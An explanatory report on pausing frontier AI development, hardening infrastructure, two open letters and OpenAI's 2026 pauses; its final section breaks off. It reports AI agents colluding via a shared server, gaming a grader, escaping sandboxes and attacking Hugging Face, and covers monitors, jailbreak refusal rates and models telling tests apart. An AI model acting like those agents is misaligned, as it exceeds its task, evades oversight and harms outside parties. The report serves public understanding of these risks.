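# Pausing Frontier AI Development and Protecting Critical Infrastructure Before Releases

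## What can be paused, and what hardening means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, and the same skill lets them find mistakes in other people's software, including the programs that run banks, hospitals and power stations. Some people therefore want companies to slow or stop the development of frontier models for a time. Others would let development continue but keep a finished model from the public until the operators of essential services have secured their systems against the attacks it makes easier.

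A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity, so a call for one means little unless it names the activity. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the second essay also announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. That delay is a pause in the ordinary sense of the word, though it covers only one activity at one company.

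### Three dangers

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which someone uses a capable tool to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, cites a competition in which an AI system identified 77% of the vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) in real software. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

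AI agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can pursue a goal on a computer with little supervision, pose a different danger because they can cause harm that nobody intended. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei says the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. He acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and the *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence ends before December 2025, judged that systems of that time could not yet permanently escape human control. The report also noted that it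 had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing less reliable.

AI research could also advance faster than people can understand it. Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build more capable AI models, in its full form with no human involvement. According to Scientific American, Anthropic says AI systems may be close to designing their own successors with little human input, which it believes could raise the risk of losing control. There is some outside evidence of acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated, according to WPXI, that the company was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*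 treats automated research mainly as increasing other risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

Hardening means making systems harder to break into and easier to isolate and restore. It works against both criminals and rogue AI agents, since both may have to exploit the same flaws. It does not address AI research that moves too fast for the people doing it to follow.

### The stages at which a developer can stop

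A frontier model goes through several stages, which overlap in practice. The first is research, when staff test designs on a small scale and collect and clean data. A pause at this stage would have the widest effect, because everything later depends on it, but outsiders would have trouble detecting small experiments because they need little equipment. Models already on the market would remain there. An earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a narrower pause. A developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would stop certain research and development activities. Other developers would learn of the result and stop related work, and all of them would resume only if certain conditions were met.

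Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body data. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pausing at this stage delays the next base model and the next large jump in ability, but other work continues. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that Anthropic's smaller-scale internal research continues during its delay and will recover some of the lost time. Product releases continue too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, the same month the postponed training was due to begin. It also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one.

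The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computing power when models are used, and less from making models bigger. A halt to pretraining alone would therefore block less progress now than it would have a few years ago.

Part of that later training is reinforcement learning. Developers set the model tasks, reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. For mathematics and code, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. Stopping at this stage limits the coding skill that attackers want and gives staff time to examine what habits the model has learned from the rewards. But a thief might still copy the base model from the machines that store it, and research on other models can continue.

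The next stage that can be paused is internal use, when a company's own staff use a new model for code and experiments before any customer sees it. Outsiders know little about how they do this, and a hold on public release does not stop it. A developer could withhold a model from the public for months while using it to build the next one, so anyone chiefly worried about runaway research needs a pause on internal use and gains little from a later one. Anthropic has tried a small version of this pause. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) is exempt, and Tech Trenches complains that the company itself decides which work qualifies. Internal pauses also matter for stray agents. The agents in the July attack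 were under evaluation, not in use by customers, so delaying release would not have prevented it.

After internal use, a developer may choose a restricted release, giving the model to selected organisations before or instead of the public. This lets defenders work with the model while keeping it from most would-be attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model strong at finding software flaws. Software makers got access to repair their products, but the public did not. During a restricted release, the developer continues to use the model, and a partner's access could still leak.

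General release opens the model to anyone, usually through a website or a programming interface, while the model itself stays on computers the developer controls. The developer can still filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Users can sometimes get around the filters by rephrasing a harmful request or splitting it into small steps. Competitors can also train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, so a model's abilities can spread even if its inner workings are secret. Stopping short of general release prevents most people from doing either, but it also denies them the model's ordinary uses.

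The last step is to publish the weights, the numerical settings that a model acquires in training. Anyone can then download, run and modify the resulting open-weight model, which especially benefits researchers and firms with little money. But the developer cannot recall it, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and their use of it may go unmonitored. If the company declares a pause after publishing the weights, existing copies keep working. Withholding the weights avoids this problem and lets every other stage continue.

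### The life of a vulnerability

Software makers, independent researchers, criminals, and now AI models discover flaws in software. A flaw is a zero-day if no fix exists when someone finds or uses it. A well-intentioned finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainer, who can then write a patch, a change to the software that fixes the flaw.

Private reports usually need a deadline, because without one a maker may not fix the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker issues a fix within that time, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix became available; if not, it publishes at the deadline. In 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline falls, without technical details (Willis, 2025). It did so because of a delay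 the public rarely sees, in which the maker of a chip's software may have finished a fix that the companies building devices around the chip have not yet put into their own updates. Willis wrote that, for users, the flaw is fixed only when they download and install the update.

Publishing a patch can increase the risk to everyone who has not yet installed it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions, see what changed, and infer where the weakness lies. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are You Ready For The Patch Wave?* (2026) points out that criminals rarely need a zero-day while so many systems remain unpatched. Keeping the patch secret does not easily solve the problem, because operators cannot install a patch they have not received.

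The security firm GreyNoise (2026) observed this in a campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. PaperCut's maker published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. Four days later an attacker downloaded the versions from before and after the fix and had AI agents analyse the difference. The first break-in at a real victim came just under four hours later. The following day the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and the campaign eventually compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

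An operator that installed the repair in the first four days closed the flaw before this attacker started. GreyNoise saw the attacker take full control of the network at only 12 organisations, and a web firewall blocked at least one attempt. Nearly half of the compromised installations were in education, and 13 were in a category that combines manufacturing and industry with energy and utilities. Although the case is good evidence of how fast a known flaw can lead to a mass attack, it supports few conclusions about power stations.

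Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes an automated attack system that Google's threat researchers found in November 2026. Its owners had set it up to compare code before and after patches and to carry out attack steps without a human approving each one. Google did not show that all of the system's attacks worked.

### A small water utility

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, hospitals, banking, transport and communications, whose failure would seriously harm a country. Much of it depends on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US standards agency NIST, stresses that these systems have their own performance, reliability and safety requirements.

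A small town's water utility can restart its billing computers overnight to install an update. Updating the controllers that run the pumps and regulate the chlorine is harder. They may be as old as the pumps, and their maker may no longer issue patches. If patches are still available, someone has to check that the patch applies to that model of controller, test it, and install it at a time when the plant can run by hand if the controller fails to restart. That work may fall to one technician, or to a contractor who looks after several towns and connects to the controllers over the internet.

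That connection is fairly recent. In *Load-Bearing*, a study of AI in critical infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that utilities began to link their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They fear the same will happen as operators hand control tasks to AI. A model that fails at a bank may produce a needless fraud alert, they note, but a failed control system at a utility may cut off the water supply.

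Attacks on exposed controllers do not require AI. In October 2026 attackers got into refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets, and some of the controllers ended up at extreme temperatures. Eurasia Review reports no public evidence that AI agents took part, and investigators have not confirmed how the attackers got in. France's incident-response agency advised taking the controllers' management pages off the public internet, checking the settings, and reconnecting through protected networks.

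The water utility could do the same this week, without waiting for a patch. It could also let the contractor read the instruments but not change them, separate the billing network from the pumps, and practise running the plant by hand. All of this is hardening, and it may be most of the hardening available for old equipment. Urgent patching carries a risk, since a bad update can interrupt the process it is supposed to protect. Eurasia Review suggests that operators agree in advance on safe temporary restrictions, and that governments measure the time from a usable warning to confirmed protection instead of counting the patches operators eventually installed.

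### What a delay can buy

A head start is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equal one. A developer creates one by holding back a general release while defenders use the model, but other developers determine how long it lasts. According to WPXI, Amodei puts the usual gap between one American developer and the next at a few months at most, and the usual American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months. Under Project Zero's rules, a single flaw can take up to 120 days to go from private report to published details. One company's lead over its nearest rival may therefore give software makers time for about one round of repairs, and leave utilities little time to install them.

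Pausing training, by contrast, can delay the next jump in attacking ability for as long as other developers also pause or lag behind. It does not stop attackers from using existing models, as the PaperCut attacker did with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also postpones better flaw-finding tools for defenders. Whether the delay is worth that loss depends heavily on what operators do in the meantime, because neither a training pause nor a delayed release repairs any controllers.

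When software makers use a head start well, their customers have more patches to install. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects AI to expose large numbers of old flaws in quick succession and warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". The water utility will receive more updates at once and still have only one technician to install them. Each update also gives clues about the flaws it fixes to anyone who compares the old and new versions.

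## Two open letters: the six-month pause of 2023 and the employees' statement of 2026

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter did not mention software flaws or infrastructure, and it came about three years before British officials began to warn of a patch wave.

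### What the 2023 letter asked for

The institute wanted the pause to start immediately, to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Most AI research could continue, and so could the sale and use of existing models.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, and outside experts would audit the protocols. Systems that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also asked governments for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic material, a system of audits and certificates, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

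Nobody can measure how powerful a model is before training it. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in and pausing runs above some threshold. It did not name a threshold, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so outsiders could only have estimated where to set one.

Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories a week after the letter's date, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Some early signatures were false because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check names. The institute's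 selection of prominent signatories includes three researchers from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

No major developer stopped. In May 2023, within the six months, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Governments took up parts of the longer list, but this did not slow training. The White House obtained voluntary promises from seven companies to test models before release, and in November Britain hosted an international summit on the risks of frontier models. As late as November 2026, the science magazine Nautilus reported that the American and Chinese governments had refused to slow AI through regulation.

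### Was there anything to do with the time?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In his September 2026 essay, he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of that period could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI might advance, also believes a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. He adds that an unproductive pause could make people less willing to try another.

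*Is It Time for a Pause?* (2023), an essay published the month after the letter, took a different view. It called the moment "an obvious golden age for alignment work", because researchers finally had models powerful enough for useful experiments on changing a model's behaviour and detecting deception. They already had some deception to study. The Future of Life Institute pointed to OpenAI's documentation of GPT-4, which described how testers could prompt the model to trick a worker on an odd-jobs website into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. That deception was requested, which makes it very different from the swarm's attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had asked for. The essay also had in mind five years of progress, ten times the letter's six-month minimum.

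Other opponents expected a pause to return alignment research to its state before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers then had no general-purpose model to experiment on and worked mainly on theory, much of which these opponents think aged badly. The comparison is weak because researchers in a 2023 pause would still have had GPT-4.

Much useful work, including most hardening, did not need better models. *We're Not Ready*, an essay whose writer would have chosen an immediate worldwide pause, gives information security as an example of a protective measure that could take years to build up. A water utility could have taken its pump controllers off the public internet in 2023 as easily as in 2026, and governments could have started to register large computing centres. Amodei's objection is therefore strong against a pause for alignment research on the models of 2023, but much weaker against a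 pause for security and regulation. A better objection to the latter is that six months is too short. The institute conceded that its governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that the pause would build the political will for them.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) is harsher on the letter. It points out that three years later, humanity has survived and American unemployment is 4.3%. This counts against the institute's claim that the moment to stop had already arrived, but it is poor evidence about stronger models, and the piece came out a month before the Hugging Face attack.

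People who now agree that more time would help disagree about how much is needed. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, so companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), who signed the 2023 letter, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 is not enough and the driver has to stop. Anyone who believes the work will take many years has little reason to think 2023 was too early to start.

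### Rivals who carry on, and benefits that arrive late

If only some developers pause, the lead could pass to those who care least about safety. One commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay against pausing, made this point about any company or country that stops alone, and added that rivals would not believe a promise to pause without some assurance. The institute replied that it was asking only a very small number of developers to pause and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

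That was roughly true in 2023 and offered little comfort to OpenAI. Google presented Gemini about nine months after the release of GPT-4, so a six-month pause by OpenAI alone would have used up two-thirds of its lead. By 2026 the usual gap between American developers was a few months at most, on Amodei's estimate, and a company that stopped alone for six months would probably fall behind. The institute did ask for all key actors to stop together, which would solve the problem, but it proposed no way to check that they had. It suspected that the companies themselves wanted a pause and felt unable to take one. Many of their employees said much the same in 2026. (Competition with China raises further problems, which belong with the proposals for a worldwide pause.)

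A pause also delays the benefits of the next models. Amodei, who expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a future model leads to a cure for a disease that kills 600,000 people a year. If a six-month pause delays that cure by six months, up to 300,000 more people die. The number would be lower if the timetable depended mainly on clinical trials and manufacturing, because a slightly later model would then hardly delay the cure.

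For comparison, a pause that lowered the chance of a catastrophe killing all eight billion people by one in 27,000 would save about the same number of lives on average. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, though supporters may think a pause would easily achieve it. A pause could also raise the risk if it helps careless developers or makes the next jump in ability more abrupt. Knowing the size of the lost benefits is therefore little help in judging a pause until we know whether it would make anyone safer.

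### The stock of unused computing power

The most technical objection to a pause is that factories keep making chips and companies keep buying them. When the pause ends, companies can start a much larger training run than the last one. People in the field call this unused capacity a compute overhang.

Suppose that the computation in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, near the upper end of published estimates, and let the last run before the pause have size 1. After *t* years, the available chips can support a run of size 5<sup>*t*</sup>. The first run after a six-month pause can therefore be √5, or about 2.2, times the size of the last run before it. The table compares the pause with uninterrupted growth and with a year in which developers slow growth from fivefold to 2.2-fold. It treats each run as instantaneous, although real runs take weeks or months.

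| Months from the start | No pause | Six-month pause, then the largest possible run | Slower growth for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | no run | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | no run | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 2.2 |

At six months, the largest run is the same size with or without the pause, or smaller with the pause if companies order fewer chips while they cannot train. The overhang therefore does not produce a bigger model than the world would have had anyway, and the dispute is about the skipped runs of size 1.3 and 1.7. Each of those models would have let developers watch for new dangers and test safeguards on something only slightly more capable than before, and would have given defenders a chance to adjust. After the pause, everyone has to deal with a model of size 2.2 when the largest they have experience with is size 1.

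How much this matters depends on how abruptly dangerous abilities appear. If they grow gradually with computation, a factor of 2.2 is a modest step. A company that trains one new base model a year already takes fivefold steps. A six-month pause just after one of its runs might not skip any of its own models, though it would skip those its rivals would have trained during those months. If researchers keep working on a small scale during the pause and their methods improve threefold a year, the jump in effective computation after six months is about 3.9 times (√5 × √3). After a two-year pause with fivefold annual growth, the stock of chips alone would support a run 25 times the size of the last.

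The objection also assumes that developers go straight to the largest run they can afford. If they instead resumed the old trend where they had left it, with a run of size 1.3 two months after the pause ended, they would skip nothing and stay six months behind. That would require a limit on the size of runs after the pause, which competitors would have strong reason to break. The institute's letter quoted with approval an OpenAI statement about agreeing to limit the growth of computing power for new models, but it did not describe how to restart after the pause.

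Davidson suggests comparing a pause with a slowdown that produces the same total delay, and expects the slowdown to be better for solving alignment problems as they come up. The last column of the table shows why. At the end of the year the largest run is 2.2, which the original trend would have reached six months earlier. The delay is six months, as in a pause followed by gradual growth, but developers have trained the models in between. However, the chip stock would by then support a run of size 5, so the slowdown leaves as many chips idle as the pause did, and someone still has to enforce a limit.

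A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* described a partial version of the same effect, in which progress after a pause gradually catches up with the old trend. Powerful AI arrives later than it would have without the pause, but safety researchers have less time to work with nearly finished systems before it does. Catching up also reduces the benefits lost to the pause, because the cure in the earlier example would arrive less than six months late. A critic who expects developers to catch up completely can't also claim that the pause would delay these benefits by the full six months.

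### The employees' statement of 2026

On 28 July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, staff at the companies that the 2023 letter had asked to pause published their own statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It said the world might need "the option to buy time", but every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools to slow the whole frontier did not exist. Its only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop such tools.

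The headline of Gold's (2026) CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, went further than the employees' statement. Stan (2026) noted in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the employees did not ask anyone to pause or slow down yet.

Stan counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and by September there were 1,386. They included Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

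The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the first evening of 546 signatures at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. Support was strongest at Anthropic. The great majority of employees had not signed by then, though some may not have seen the statement.

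Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the 2026 statement. OpenAI wrote that AI development may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and offered to help build the tools. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said on a podcast the same day that pacing might be necessary to give "enough time for society to harden around these new capability levels". Gold reported that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

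The signatories disagree. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

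### The two texts side by side

| | 2023 letter | 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | AI laboratories, then governments if the laboratories did not act | The US government |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing |
| Activity concerned | Training above a level of capability | Automated AI development |
| Start | Immediately | No date |
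| Length | At least six months | No length |
| Who takes part | "All key actors" | The whole frontier, across countries |
| Checking compliance | Public and verifiable, with no method | No mention, beyond "technical and governance tools" |
| Use of the time | Shared safety protocols, with outside audits | Address emerging risks, develop security measures, strengthen oversight |
| Other measures | Regulators, tracking of computing power, watermarks, audits, liability, research money | None, though it mentions existing work to monitor model releases |
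| Harms feared | Propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that replace people, loss of control | Capabilities that outrun understanding and control |

The employees kept the 2023 letter's worry about losing control and dropped nearly everything that had made it hard to sign. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be premature, or doubts it will ever be necessary, can still want the means to carry one out. thezvi considers this separation of preparing from acting one of the statement's main strengths. The employees also started from the problem of unequal compliance, which the institute had answered mostly with reassurance. They listed security measures among the uses of the time a slowdown would provide, so their statement is closer to hardening than the 2023 letter was.

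The narrower request would be harder to monitor. A training run above a certain size needs many chips in one place, so outsiders have some chance of noticing it. Automated research can go on inside a company with a model that no customer has seen, so limiting it would require far closer inspection. The employees did not describe the tools, set a date for having them, or say what should trigger their use and who would decide. The *Coordinated Pausing* scheme of 2023 had a trigger, which was a failed test for dangerous capabilities, and Michael Chen gives the capacity to develop biological weapons as an example.

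Amodei linked to the statement in September when he set out a three-step plan for pacing, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him that the frontier needed pacing. *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express recalled that Musk had signed the 2023 letter when many industry leaders opposed it. OpenAI's position had changed less than Altman's agreement might suggest. In 2023 the institute had quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and had answered, "That point is now." OpenAI's endorsement in July 2026 still put the need for pacing at some point in the future.

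## OpenAI's pauses and the restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

On 25 July 2026, three days before it endorsed the employees' statement, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Between then and October, it halted several other activities for days or weeks at a time. During that period it also released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the highest danger level for cybersecurity in its own rules.

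### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could write working attacks on flawed software. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which preceded Astra, and a research model that it never intended to release. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the filters that protect its products. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments without direct internet access, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal server.

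In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reconstructed what happened next. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had used the server as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks with no solution, and these agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they could generate the correct answers, but they wrongly assumed that the grading program would also check how they had got them, so they went to Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, and that they expected it to help the other agents.

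OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, describes agents that were trying to find or steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more strongly motivated to get information about the grader. Hiding the answers better would help if OpenAI is right, but agents trying to fool a grader might attack anything that could show them how it works.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for two months. In May, agents in training left each other notes on the package server, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to agents in an evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage on the package server, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator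 rights over it. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the flaw and reported it to the software's maker.

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, after a pause of about two days, once it had dealt with the flaw it knew about. This gave little protection against agents that could find others. The next day agents got onto the internet through a different flaw, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the importance of the message board, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

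Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruders were its own agents until 20 July.

### What OpenAI stopped

That day OpenAI stopped the evaluation and cut off most of the research environment's routes to the outside. By 23 July staff reported that all work with the research model's family had ended, but on 29 July they found another version running and shut that down too. OpenAI had been wrong about what was running for six days, even though it controlled all the computers and badly wanted the models off, and an outside inspector would have had even more trouble telling.

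The next pause concerned Astra, which had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, rate a model Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models rated High, the level below Critical, and during development as well for Critical models.

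OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It therefore applied development safeguards before confirming the rating that would make them compulsory.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI did not mention any halt to pretraining.

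OpenAI used the time to separate risky work from the internet and to extend its monitoring, which had not covered all training and testing with tools. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of output, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a warning. If the alert is serious and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But staff did receive an alarm on 27 June and let the run continue, so the instruction to pause when in doubt may matter more than the better detectors.

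Monitoring models in use also requires about 20% more computing power. With a fixed supply of chips, monitored work would slow by about a sixth for as long as the system runs, because work that took 100 units of computing would take 120. OpenAI warns that the extra computing needed varies a great deal between kinds of work. If permanent, this slowdown could eventually delay research more than a two-week stop does.

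OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. The table lists these stops and two later ones.

| When | Trigger | Activity stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting | Who checked | What changed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5–7 July | Agents' takeover of the package server | Cyber evaluations | Other research, on a rebuilt server | Repairs to the server | OpenAI | Closure of one flaw and removal of a shared login |
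| From 20 July | Evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | The evaluation, then all work with the research model and its derivatives | Customer products, and research that staff cleared case by case | Approval of each piece of work; the research model stayed off | OpenAI; the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings about the attack | Stronger sandboxes, far less network access |
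| Two weeks, announced 18 August | The attack, and signs of Astra's cyber ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training, other research, customer products | Harder research environments, wider monitoring | OpenAI | New alarm and shutdown rules |
| From 7 August | Tests that could not rule out a Critical rating | Astra work below the new security requirements | Astra work that met them | Transfer of each task to a secure environment | OpenAI | Monitoring of all Astra use with tools |
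| Until 28 August | The same concerns | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI | More evidence on how the models behaved |
| 20 September–1 October | A research model's access to the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Tests of the containment | Repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems | OpenAI | Training without live internet access |
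| From late September | Internal safety tests | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Availability of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's safety standards | OpenAI | Formal safety reviews between stages |

### Who could use Astra, and for what

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days while taking it. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

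The rollout began two days later. According to the launch notice quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, a limited set of organisations would get Astra first, and all paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow "over the coming days". OpenAI therefore limited general access to the model only briefly, but it restricted the model's use for advanced cybersecurity for longer.

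OpenAI gave ordinary customers a version of Astra trained to refuse harmful cyber requests, and added filters and monitoring. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get refusals on a wider range of subjects. A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work from the start. Other defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme for widening access to its strongest models. In an April cybersecurity plan, OpenAI had rejected both releasing such abilities without restriction and confining them to a few selected organisations. Anthropic, by contrast, kept an entire model from the public under Project Glasswing.

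This division depends on how well the refusals work. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real odds should be lower, because separate filters also examine requests and OpenAI can restrict an account that keeps trying. OpenAI also expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work, and even long tasks unrelated to security.

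### Two tests with opposite results

OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not attack anyone of its own accord. It planted tempting targets around the hardest tasks from the July evaluation to see whether a model would pursue the targets instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

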